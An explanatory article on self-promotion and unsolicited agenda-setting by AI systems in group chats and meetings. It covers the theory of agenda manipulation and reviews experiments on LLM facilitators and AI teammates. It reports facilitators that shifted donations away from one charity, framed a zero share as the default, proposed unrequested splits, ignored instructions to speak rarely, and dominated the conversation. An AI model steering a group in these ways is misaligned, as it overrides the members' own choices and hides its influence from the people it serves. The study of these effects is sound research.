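# Self-promotion and unsolicited agenda-setting by AI participants in group discussions

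## What counts as self-promotion or agenda-setting in a group

Most people who use AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude use them alone, but software companies now also put these systems into group conversations, such as work chats, video meetings and online forums. There, an AI can influence a group's decisions in favour of itself, the company that made it, or a position nobody asked it to take. Self-promotion and unsolicited agenda-setting are two forms of that influence. Both are familiar from human groups, where a colleague may turn every meeting towards his own project, or a chair may leave an awkward item until people have to go. Social scientists developed much of the relevant theory in the 1970s.

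### The roles an AI can hold

Whether an AI is wrong to push a topic or outcome depends largely on its role. A facilitator runs the discussion and does not argue for an outcome. Microsoft offers an agent called Facilitator for meetings in Teams, its chat and video program. Microsoft says the agent looks for an agenda in the meeting invitation, posts it in the chat, runs a timer for the topics, and prompts people to define their goals if it finds no agenda. It also takes notes while people talk and summarises the key decisions and open questions. Any participant can edit the notes, which provides a check on the agent only if somebody reads them.

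Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a product that puts one shared Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into a channel (a standing chat room) in the workplace messaging service Slack. Anyone in the channel can give it a task by tagging it. When its "ambient" setting is on, Claude also posts updates that nobody requested, flags information from other channels, and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, explains that the system uses the conversation, its memory and its standing instructions "to decide when to participate in the chat". Claude may not be the only AI in the channel. Slack (2026) lists coding agents from several companies that a team can tag into a conversation, including Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, reported in September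 that ChatGPT, which people can already add to group chats in its own app, is coming to Slack and Teams.

A delegate stands in for one person, so its job is to be partisan. In 2026 the venture capital investor Dorothy Chang organised a dinner in New York for 22 founders and investors while 14 of their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) held a parallel conversation in an online chatroom. The Indian Express quoted her as saying of the agents, "They are advocating on our behalf." The last role is the forum poster, found on Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that went viral in February 2026. Agents there post and reply to one another, mostly on technical subjects. The role has almost no job description, so it is hard to say when an agent has exceeded it.

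### Definitions, and four questions to ask

Agenda-setting means influencing what a group discusses, in what order and in which terms, and which options the group chooses between. It is not wrong in itself. Somebody has to do it, and it is most of a facilitator's job. It is unsolicited when the group did not ask for it and the role the group gave the AI does not require it.

Self-promotion means favouring one's own contributions, standing or maker beyond what their merit supports. Suppose a team asks which coding agent should fix a bug, and Claude recommends itself. If Claude is the best agent available for that bug, the answer is correct and isn't self-promotion. Someone would have to compare the agents independently to find out, and nobody does that in an ordinary working day.

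Steering, the broadest of these terms, is any directional effect the AI has on what the group concludes, whether or not anyone intended it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested facilitators built from large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) and found shifts in how groups allocated resources but no change in their overall level of consensus.

These things come apart in practice, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any contribution:

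1. Whose aim does it serve? It could be the model's own, its maker's, one group member's, or the operator's (the operator is the company or person who deploys the system and writes its standing instructions).
2. Did the group ask for it, directly or through the role it gave the AI?
3. Did the group know about the aim?
4. Did the outcome change?

Calling an aim a model's "own", as the first question does, need not imply that the model has an inner life. It is enough that the model's output keeps pushing towards the same result across many conversations and nobody's instructions explain it. Adam Pryor, an AI consultant, warns in an article carried by The Indian Express that assigning too much "agency" to these systems leads people to outsource their judgement. He may be right, but a steady tilt in the output would exist even if nobody assigned the model any agency.

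At Chang's dinner, her own agent opened the chat by inviting the others to introduce themselves and state an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of it). An agent called Rhea, which belongs to Nitish Garg, founder of the AI company CellCog, described the podcast it hosts and offered guest spots to the other agents. CellCog created that podcast, and Rhea's title there is head of growth, so the aim was plausibly CellCog's. But the opening message had invited offers, and everyone involved knew that the agents represented their owners. One of the human guests said that the agents "didn't achieve anything". This promotion was mostly harmless. If Rhea made the same pitch in a channel where a team was choosing a supplier and assumed that the AI was neutral, the answers to the second and third questions would both change.

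The fourth question is the one people most often confuse with the others. A campaign can be hidden even if it fails completely, and a facilitator with no aim can change a result by writing a lopsided summary. So a measured shift in a group's decisions is not evidence of anyone's motive, and leaked instructions telling a model to praise its maker are not evidence that the praise worked.

### A warning and a campaign

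An unrequested message is only a weak sign of trouble on its own. If a team is about to book a venue and the AI in the channel points out, unasked, that the venue's fire certificate expired last week, everybody is glad of the message. Now suppose the AI suggests a different venue on Monday and again on Tuesday, cites the original venue's bad reviews but not the alternative's, and puts the alternative at the top of every list it makes. That pattern is hard to defend, even though someone could defend each message individually.

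The warning bears on a decision the group is already making, members can check it, and the AI has nothing more to add once they have heard it. In the campaign, the AI keeps pushing for the same outcome whatever the group replies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same AI would have posted the same warning if the *other* venue's certificate had lapsed. An investigator with access to the model can test this by running both versions many times and counting how often the warning appears in each, which can't be done with a human colleague.

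The distinction isn't always clear. If a group brushes off a real hazard, an AI that repeats its warning will look like a campaigner to anyone who doesn't know about the hazard. Reminders from Claude Tag's ambient setting can also be hard to classify. A reminder about a quiet thread is helpful if people forgot it, but if they had tacitly decided the matter wasn't worth more of their time, the reminder puts it back on the agenda. The team accepted such reminders in general when someone enabled the setting, but it is less clear whether it accepted that particular one.

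### Routes of influence

An AI can steer a group by taking speaking turns, choosing topics, ordering and framing the options, summarising, anchoring the group on a number, or arguing openly.

Taking the floor is the crudest form of self-promotion or agenda-setting. Discussion time is limited, and an AI that can reply within seconds can fill much of it. A facilitator that assigns speaking turns can control that time more subtly. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of group discussions for ethics education, an AI facilitator controlled the speaking turns and the time spent on each phase. Participants generally found this reassuring, though some also had trouble keeping up, partly because of the AI's quick pace. One said that things went by too fast to process, "but the summaries helped me keep up."

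According to that remark, the AI shaped the discussion in two ways, by setting the pace and then by summarizing what people had missed. A summary has to leave things out, so a participant who relies on it gets the discussion as the AI selected it. The study gives no sign that the selection was slanted, but any slant would have been hardest to notice for the people who most needed the summary.

Choosing topics covers raising them, dropping them and bringing them back. With Facilitator, this power stays mostly with people, since the agent takes the agenda from the invitation, the meeting notes or a participant who types it into the chat. Framing is how a topic is presented, and it can be skewed unintentionally. Todorova describes how Hema Thanki, a product marketer at Anthropic, asked Claude to turn a Slack thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers. After the first draft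 and a round of fact-checking, Thanki noticed that a truncated copy of the thread had skewed the framing, and she pasted in the fuller context. She caught the problem because she knew the thread, and a colleague who hadn't read it would probably have taken the first version as a fair account.

Anchoring works through the first figure that anyone mentions. If the opening suggestion for a group's budget is £40,000, later proposals tend to stay closer to £40,000 than they otherwise would, even if the figure was arbitrary. An AI that members expect to be good with numbers is well placed to supply that first figure. Members can see open advocacy and answer it, which is a reason to worry about it less than about the other routes of influence, though it may still be very persuasive.

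Ordering the options sounds like the most innocent of the seven. It is also the one with a clean mathematical demonstration.

### Three voters and three orders

Ann, Ben and Cleo must choose between options A, B and C. Ann ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A. Cleo ranks them C, A, B.

When the options are compared two at a time, each contest is decided by two votes to one. A beats B because Ann and Cleo prefer it, B beats C because Ann and Ben prefer it, and C beats A because Ben and Cleo prefer it. Each person's ranking is sensible, yet the majority's preference is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in the eighteenth century, and such circles are named after him.

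Now let the group vote on one pair first and put the winner against the option left over. There are three ways to do this:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins. A chair who wants A only has to suggest that the group choose between B and C first. Everyone votes honestly, and the chair never has to speak in favor of A.

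The chair can still get any of the three results if all three voters know each other's rankings and think ahead, though the order that produces each result changes. In the first row, the voters know that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. So the first vote, officially A against B, is a choice between ending up with C and ending up with B. Ann and Ben both prefer B to C, so they vote for B (Ann against her own favourite), and B wins. The same reasoning gives C in the second row and A in the third.

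A group is protected when one option beats each of the others one against one. Theorists call this option a Condorcet winner. If Cleo instead ranks the options C, B, A, then B is a Condorcet winner, because it now beats A with the votes of Ben and Cleo and still beats C with those of Ann and Ben. B then wins under all three voting orders. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) summarizes the theory in a similar way. Strategic agenda-setting can generally steer a group, but under conditions that the paper describes as arising rather naturally in politics, a Condorcet winner exists and prevails whatever the agenda. So nobody should assume that a given committee's preferences form a circle without checking.

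The protection is weaker than it looks, though, because groups often vote on bundles of options. Even under Cleo's new ranking, which should make B safe, B loses if the chair opens with "Do we want B, or one of the other two?" and each member votes for the side that contains his or her favourite. Ann (who wants A) and Cleo (who wants C) reject B together. Then C beats A, and the group ends up with an option that two of its three members like less than B. If the chair had opened with "C, or one of the others?", B would have won.

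### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine faced the bundle problem as members of a large flying club that had to decide the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The members were to meet once and choose a fleet by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

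Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, set out a theory of how the agenda affects a group's choice, applied it to a real situation, and tested it in several series of experiments. They claimed that the way an agenda groups the alternatives is a major factor in what a group chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to capture in a mathematical model. The work later appeared as two articles, and the model is in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978).

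The model deals with votes between sets of options. For example, "a larger fleet" and "a smaller fleet" each cover several possible fleets, so a member needs some rule for choosing between them. One member might back the set that includes her favourite fleet, while another might avoid the set that includes the fleet he can't stand. Plott and Levine gave each rule a probability, instead of trying to work out which one each person would use, and predicted how the group as a whole was likely to vote.

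The two researchers concluded from their experiments that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". That conclusion has to depend mostly on the experiments, because the club met only once, it could not vote again under a different agenda, and the researchers had a stake in the outcome. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* is suitably cautious in its general claim that "within a range of circumstances" it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, and it adds that the boundaries of that range were not yet known.

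An AI that proposes which question a meeting should settle first can influence the outcome, as a chair can. Doing this deliberately requires a fair idea of who prefers what, which an AI that has followed a team's channel for months might well have. The AI could also influence the outcome without planning to, by listing the options in whatever order the model tends to produce. Members would find it hard to tell from inside the meeting whether the influence was deliberate.

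### Why a group is not a one-to-one chat

In a private chat, being helpful means doing roughly what the user wants, within limits. If Ann alone asks an AI for the best case for A, it can write one and nobody has a complaint. Once Ben and Cleo join the conversation, no single user's wishes settle what is helpful. With the first set of rankings above, the AI can't solve this by serving the majority, because whichever option it presents as the will of the group, there is another option that two of the three members prefer.

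In the thread that Thanki handed to Claude, people disagreed about what the sales representative needed and whether the existing technical material would do. Thanki asked Claude to write the one-page document the representative was asking for, and Claude produced a draft about two minutes later. Her request was reasonable, and Todorova mentions no objection from anyone. Still, once a draft exists, people tend to discuss what to change in it and stop asking whether the team needed a new document at all. By quickly doing what one member asked, Claude had probably helped to close a question that others still considered open.

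Members also differ in how much say they have over the AI. According to Microsoft, only people with the right licence can prompt Facilitator, though everyone in the meeting can read the prompts and replies. This visibility is an advantage over Copilot, Microsoft's personal assistant in Teams, where prompts are private to the person who typed them. If one member asks Facilitator to add an agenda item, the others can see who asked.

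That openness covers requests typed into the chat, but not the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is usually hidden from other participants. Claude Tag logs everything Claude has done and who requested it, and Anthropic offers that log to administrators. Todorova describes a legal review channel at Anthropic in which a product counsel, Molly Villagra, set the rules that Claude applies to every marketing document and had Claude propose changes to them each Friday for her approval. That seems right for legal review, since it is the lawyers' job to set the standard. In a committee of equals, the same arrangement would give one member far more control over the agenda than the others, and they might not know it.

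## A facilitator that changed how groups divided money among charities

In the larger of the two studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups with an LLM facilitator gave a women's rights charity a smaller share of a real donation budget than groups that talked by themselves. The researchers had not asked the facilitators to favour any charity and had explicitly told them not to introduce ideas. Aaron Parisi and four colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiment in November 2025 and published it in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

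### Five minutes to split a budget

The researchers recruited 879 participants (846 different people, since a few took part twice) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were in groups of three and used animal names such as Badger and Swan. Each group completed three rounds, each with three charities from a list of nine. In each round, members privately divided a budget among the charities, chatted by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again.

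The researchers gave $7,200 to the nine charities based on the groups' final allocations. They told participants beforehand that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the split, so even a member who cared about one of the charities had a reason to settle with the rest of the group. Participants earned $15 an hour whatever they decided.

Study 1 compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The researchers chose these 2025 models partly because they were fast enough for a live chat. Each received a general instruction to speak rarely and a one-sentence description of its job, which was to help the group explore how to split the donation and move towards an exact split. All 68 groups in the final data had a facilitator in every round.

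Study 2, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and varied its strategy. A summarising facilitator restated people's views, pointed out where they overlapped or clashed, and suggested next steps. A "principles-based" facilitator had a list of six common failings, such as drifting off topic, agreeing without giving reasons, or leaving one member silent. Its instructions let it speak only when it spotted one of these failings. Every group had one round with each facilitator and one with none, in random order.

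### Putting a number on agreement

The main outcome was how much closer together the chat brought the three members. To measure this, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for how far several people's ratings agree. It compares the disagreement in a group with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

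In one chat, participants called Gorilla, Bear and Pig opened with these percentages:

| | Global Fund for Women | Clean Ocean Action | Rainforest Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Bear | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Pig | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The observed disagreement is the average squared gap between two members' percentages for the same charity. For the Global Fund for Women, the gaps are 15, 20 and 5, so the squares are 225, 400 and 25. The nine squared gaps for the three charities add up to 1,000, so the average is 111.1. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared gap over all 36 possible pairs of the nine percentages, regardless of charity, which is 337.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 111.1 ÷ 337.5, or 0.67.

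The researchers then converted alpha to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (300 × alpha + 100) ÷ 4, which gives this group 75.3. When three people divide a budget among three charities, the lowest possible alpha is minus one third, which occurs when each person gives everything to a different charity. The formula converts that worst case to 0 and perfect agreement to 100. If Gorilla, Bear and Pig had all finished on 50/25/25, the group would have scored 100, a gain of about 25 points.

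The measure works poorly when members divide the money almost equally. Three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 nearly agree, yet they score 0, the same as three people who each give everything to a different charity, because the chance figure shrinks along with the gaps. The researchers also tried other measures, including the plain distance between members' allocations, which doesn't have this problem. On that measure, members moved closer together by 16.0 without a facilitator, 17.6 with the summarising one and 15.8 with the principles-based one, and differences that small could easily be chance. So the weakness probably didn't produce the main result.

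### No extra agreement

That main result showed no significant effect from either facilitator. In Study 2, the chat raised the agreement score by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. Each average has a standard error (the amount it typically varies by chance) of about two points. The researchers describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller gain under the principles-based facilitator than under none.

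There wasn't much room to improve. Without a facilitator, at least half of the chats in Study 2 ended in complete agreement.

A null result also depends on how many groups there were to find an effect in. Before starting, the researchers worked out the number of groups they needed, G, with a standard formula:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d², rounded up

Here d is the smallest effect worth finding, expressed as the difference between two conditions divided by how much that difference varies from group to group. The value z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is and rises with the number of comparisons, while z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For Study 1, with three comparisons, the formula gives (2.394 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.35², or 85.5. For Study 2, with two comparisons and a smaller d, it gives (2.241 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.19², or 263.3.

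| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect (d) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups required | 86 | 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Chance of detecting the target effect | 69% | 73% |

The researchers recruited 258 people for Study 1, exactly enough for 86 groups of three, and 796 for Study 2, enough for 265. This left almost no spare participants, and the researchers had to discard a whole group if one member dropped out. Both studies fell short of their targets, though not severely.

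Going by the reported standard errors, an effect of 0.19 in Study 2 is roughly eight points on the 100-point scale, assuming a group's result in one round doesn't predict its result in the next. So the study is decent evidence against a large gain in agreement, but it can't rule out a gain of a few points.

An AI facilitator did help groups agree in another study. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between job candidates, with some of the relevant facts known to only one member. The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, summarised, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives without knowing which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one, and facilitated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously. In the charity task,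 everyone had the same information from the start, so there were no hidden facts for a facilitator to draw out. Parisi's team suggest this as a reason why their facilitators may have made so little difference.

### What did change

The agreement score measures how close members' allocations are to each other, regardless of which split they choose. Three people who all choose 60/20/20 score 100, as do three who all choose 0/50/50. Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the principles-based facilitator than in rounds with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less in rounds with the summarising facilitator.

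An equal three-way split would give each charity 33.3%, so a loss of 5.5 points is sizeable within one round. The loss in dollars was modest because each facilitator was present in only a third of the rounds, and each charity came up in only one of a group's three rounds. The Fund received $712 of the $6,281 donated in Study 2. A rough calculation, which ignores the extra weight for groups in agreement, suggests that the two facilitators cost it about $65.

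The researchers call this "algorithmic steering" and report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. There are still several reasons to be cautious about this result.

The researchers designed the study to measure agreement, and they say that the steering results "should be interpreted as exploratory". Nine charities and two facilitators made 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed the usual significance test, which gives a false positive one time in twenty. But the chance that at least one would pass a one-in-a-thousand test is only about 2%, so the number of comparisons can't explain the result.

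The researchers compared both facilitators with the same rounds without a facilitator, so the two shifts against the Fund don't independently confirm each other. If the groups in those rounds happened to be unusually generous to the Fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share.

Members of a group are also not independent of each other. If Gorilla, Bear and Pig talk for five minutes and all leave on 50/25/25, they have made one joint decision. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which treats every observation as independent, so it would have overstated the evidence if they entered each person's allocation separately. In the worst case, members always agree exactly, so three allocations provide only as much information as one, and the test statistic is too large by a factor of about 1.73 (the square root of three). Correcting for this would change a p-value of exactly one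 in a thousand to about one in seventeen, which misses the usual significance threshold. The actual p-value may be far smaller than one in a thousand, in which case the shift would still be significant. Repeating the analysis with one figure per group would show whether it is.

The evidence for the other shift that the researchers single out is weaker. They report that Gemini in Study 1 increased the share of money going to the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) relative to groups without a facilitator. Study 1 had no such groups, so the baseline presumably comes from Study 2, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

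The loss to Global Fund for Women is probably real, but 5.5 is an unreliable estimate of its size, because researchers who search many results and report the most striking ones tend to overestimate them.

### How a summary can move a number

The researchers read the transcripts and proposed an explanation. One member suggests an unusual split. The facilitator repeats it in a summary, as its role requires, but in neater and more official language than the member used. Everyone has now seen the proposal twice, the second time from a source that seems neutral. The proposal then acts as an anchor. Members who had no firm view adjust towards it, and the facilitator includes their new position in its next summary.

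The incentive to agree would make this more likely. People who gain influence by agreeing need a figure to agree on, and the one they keep seeing is an obvious candidate.

A Gemini transcript from Study 1 shows most of these steps. The group had to divide its budget among WildAid, IFAW and Global Housing for Orphans. Bear had given each animal charity 40% and the orphans 20%. Badger had also put more towards animals but seems, from the wording, to have given the orphans a smaller share rather than nothing. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities but added, "I can definitely change."

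Eight seconds later the facilitator posted a summary that listed Bear's 40/40/20 and Alligator's 50/50/0 but left out Alligator's offer to change. It then asked whether there was any reason to give the orphans a portion. Bear replied that 50 for each animal charity would be fine too. The facilitator credited the 50/50/0 split to Bear, proposed it to the group, and asked if anyone wanted to make a case for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody did, and all three accepted the split within about half a minute.

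The facilitator stated the 50/50/0 split in five messages and mentioned 40/40/20 only once. Its instructions were to wait for three to five messages from participants before speaking again, but near the end it replied three times in a row after a single message.

The request for "a case" seems more important than the repetition because it made zero the default for the orphans. Anyone who wanted to keep Bear's original 20% would have had to argue for it against a summary that described the group as nearly decided. This is a well-known tactic when a human chair does it on purpose.

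Still, the group might have made the same decision anyway. All three members preferred animals, Bear was flexible, and they congratulated each other on the decision afterward. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it can show that the mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs.

A GPT-5 mini transcript shows a cruder kind of influence. This group was dividing money among Rainforest Action, Aid for Children in Remote Villages and Sudan Humanitarian Aid. Six seconds after the first participant said "hi", the facilitator posted three possible splits labelled A, B and C. No participant had suggested any of these splits, but one participant soon typed "option b".

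Another participant, Swan, wanted 40% for the children, 40% for Sudan and 20% for the rainforest. Swan later wrote this as "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The facilitator listed the charities in its own order, with the rainforest first, and in its last calculation it entered Swan's figures as 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. The combined proposal it posted gave the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%. With Swan's real figures, the same calculation gives the rainforest about 14% and Sudan about 52%. The message appeared four seconds before the chat closed, too late for anyone to correct it.

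This was a bookkeeping mistake, and it moved about seven points in the proposal from Sudan to the rainforest, though members may not have followed the proposal in their private allocations. In Study 2, the researchers told the summarising facilitator never to suggest figures and the principles-based one never to introduce ideas, which should have prevented the ready-made options. Such instructions don't prevent mistakes in adding up what people have said.

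So restating proposals can plausibly shift a group, but it is less clear whether it explains the loss to Global Fund for Women. The summarising facilitator, whose main task was restating, caused a smaller shift than the principles-based one, which mostly asked questions. If restating were the cause, the reverse should have happened. Repeating unusual figures should also raise a charity's share about as often as it lowers it, unless most of the unusual figures for that charity are low.

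The researchers cite two findings in support. The facilitators often used words such as "split" and "proposed" in conversations about the Fund, but a facilitator trying to get a group to reach an exact split would use those words about any charity. The shifts were also larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more. That fits the explanation, since there would be more outliers to repeat, but averages of widely scattered figures also vary more by chance. A better test would compare a facilitator that is allowed to repeat members' figures with an otherwise identical one that isn't.

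### The missing human facilitator

The experiment had no human facilitators, so it doesn't show that an AI steers groups more than a person would. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that people rarely hire a facilitator for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to an AI is no facilitator. They add that human facilitators differ from one another, which would have made the comparisons noisier and the study more expensive.

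The first reply is a good answer for deciding whether to add an AI to a stand-up meeting, the sort of short meeting they had in mind. It doesn't tell you whether steering is a problem with AI or with facilitators generally, and there is decent evidence for the latter. In *The role of leadership in democratic deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied a nationwide series of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers had assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random, so a leader could get a sympathetic audience only by luck. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* quotes the study's conclusion that the leaders' influence on the outcome was "extremely strong".

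*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI facilitators in an experiment with 281 groups of five, each choosing a host city for a sporting event. Some groups got no help, while others got a one-off message, a human facilitator or a facilitator built on GPT-4o. The human facilitator was another participant with no professional training, and both kinds of facilitator received the same core instructions. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but the full set of facts favoured Eldoron. The AI got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human had a significant effect on the final choice.

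That is mildly reassuring, but Alsobay and colleagues gave their groups a strong initial pull towards one wrong answer, which would have made a slight push from a facilitator hard to detect. The charity task had no right answer and people had little to defend, so a slight push had more chance of deciding how they split the money.

The reply about variation between human facilitators seems to me to support the opposite conclusion about use outside the laboratory. Holding the facilitator constant makes for a cleaner experiment, but it would also make a small bias matter in practice. A chair who favors whale charities affects only the committees he chairs, and another chair who favors charities for orphans may offset him. If a company puts one model into thousands of meetings, any bias it has is the same in all of them and doesn't cancel out.

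### Feeling included

In Study 2, participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator to those without one, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Asked why, people who preferred the summarising facilitator mostly mentioned its recaps and the structure it gave the chat, while people who preferred the principles-based one mostly mentioned its questions. Many people in both sets also said that the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive, and one wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard".

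The transcripts don't support this. The researchers measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages from a group's three members. It was almost the same in all conditions: 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one. The principles-based facilitator logged uneven participation as a problem 277 times and chose "invite quiet voices" as the remedy in 251 of those cases. Not every diagnosis led to a message, but the quiet members evidently stayed about as quiet as before.

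Even in the ratings they gave straight after each round, participants didn't report feeling more heard with a facilitator. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated feeling heard at 4.5 without one and 4.4 with either kind. The sense of inclusion appeared only when they explained which round they had preferred. The researchers also claim that participants trusted the process more in the rounds where the facilitators steered. Their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and the nearest ones, on satisfaction and feeling heard, don't support the claim.

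The member who talked most was usually the facilitator:

| Facilitator | Words per chat, three people combined | Words per chat, facilitator | Facilitator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Study 1) | 122.0 | 226.2 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Study 1) | 116.2 | 538.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini (Study 1) | 99.5 | 578.9 | 85% |
| Summarising (Study 2) | 128.4 | 186.1 | 59% |
| Principles-based (Study 2) | 132.4 | 119.9 | 48% |

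An equal share among four participants would be 25%. Reading GPT-5 mini's messages alone would take more than two minutes of a five-minute chat at an ordinary reading speed. AI teammates that talk a lot raise a similar problem, but talking a lot is harder to justify for a facilitator, since its job is to get other people talking.

In Study 2, people wrote 134.4 words per chat without a facilitator and only slightly fewer with one, so the facilitators' messages mostly added to the discussion rather than replacing what people wrote. Participants also didn't seem to mind how much the facilitators wrote. In Study 1, they preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much, even though Haiku's groups gave marginally higher ratings for feeling heard.

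A company that chose its facilitator by user satisfaction would therefore have picked one of the two wordiest models and learned nothing about where the money went. The people most affected by skewed allocations would not have objected either, since participants who said the allocations mattered to them were less likely to prefer the rounds without a facilitator.

A facilitator can also improve a group's results without making its members feel that the group worked better. Córdova and colleagues found a large improvement in decisions, but members of facilitated groups rated how well their group had worked no higher than members of other groups did. The facilitator didn't make participation more equal either. One person said that "it seemed to understand me more than my teammates did."

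### Steering without an aim

If the loss to Global Fund for Women is real, it raises the question of whether Gemini was pursuing an agenda. Nobody at Google DeepMind instructed Gemini to take money from the charity, and the groups never asked it to. The groups knew that an AI was present, but they could not have noticed a shift that appears only in averages over many groups.

The tilt would reflect an aim of the model's own only if it came from a preference about the charities. If the researchers' explanation is right, the facilitator pushes towards whichever unusual figure a member mentions, and it would do the same for any charity. But if Gemini has a slight lean against the Fund, or against causes like it, the money would move in the same way.

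An experimenter could test whether the tilt came from what members said or from the model by replaying the chats with the names of Global Fund for Women and WildAid swapped, as in the venue example. The cause would be what members said if the facilitator's summaries then tilted against WildAid, and the model if they still tilted against the Fund. The published experiment randomised which charities appeared together, but it didn't include this test.

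Gemini set the agenda for Bear, Badger and Alligator when it decided that the orphans' share was the part that had to be justified, though the present evidence hardly supports saying that it had an agenda of its own. Accepting a facilitator's help in reaching a split did not oblige them to accept its choice of default. This was unsolicited agenda-setting even if it was accidental, and the orphans would have lost the same amount if it had been deliberate.

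A facilitator with no aim of its own can also be used to advance a member's aim. The researchers warn that members could learn to game an AI in their group. A member who has noticed that the facilitator repeats striking figures can open with 0% for a rival charity, then stay quiet and rely on the facilitator's summaries to persuade the others.

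## AI teammates that talk most, or argue in numbers

An AI teammate works on the task as a member of the group, so unlike a facilitator, it may argue for an outcome. But it could gain influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of its arguments. It might do most of the talking, or several AIs might take the same side and make a view look better supported than it is.

### The mountain-rescue teams

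Nia Nixon, an education researcher at the University of California, Irvine, and six colleagues published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* in July 2026. They gave teams of undergraduates 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, and 17 had three students and no AI. Lamarr ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and played a fellow team member.

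*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) reports that Lamarr, an AI teammate, talked the most and added the least new information. Students who worked with Lamarr responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and they reported less belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more Lamarr dominated the chat. The effects appeared early in the session.

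Graffius, a consultant who writes about teamwork, accepts these findings for the conditions Nixon's team tested, but he points out that the teams with an AI also had one fewer human. Students working with Lamarr could get replies from only one other person instead of two, which might have reduced their sense of belonging even if Lamarr had said nothing. Nixon's team used per-student measures to limit this problem, but a third set of teams, with two students and a quiet AI, would have dealt with it better.

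The link between Lamarr's dominance and how valued the students felt is also only a correlation, because nobody varied how much Lamarr talked. Students who felt undervalued may have typed less, which would have raised Lamarr's share of the chat without any change in its behaviour.

An earlier study, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), found that a GPT-4 teammate was also dominant, wordy and repetitive, and described it as pushing an agenda. This makes it less likely that the talkativeness was specific to one model, although both studies come from the same research group.

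### Six measures from a transcript

Nixon's team scored the conversations with Group Communication Analysis (GCA), a method that she developed with Tristan Nixon and Arthur Graesser and set out in *Group Communication Analysis* (2018). A program first turns every message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages on the same subject have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The program then gives each participant six scores:

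| Measure | What it captures | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How often someone talks | Share of all turns, minus an equal share |
| Internal cohesion | How much someone sticks to the same points | Average similarity of a person's messages to his or her own recent ones |
| Overall responsivity | How much someone responds to others | Average similarity of a person's messages to other people's recent ones |
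| Social impact | How much others respond to someone | Average similarity of other people's messages to that person's recent ones |
| Newness | How much someone adds | Average proportion of a message that earlier messages don't cover |
| Communication density | How concisely someone writes | Average length of the vector per word |

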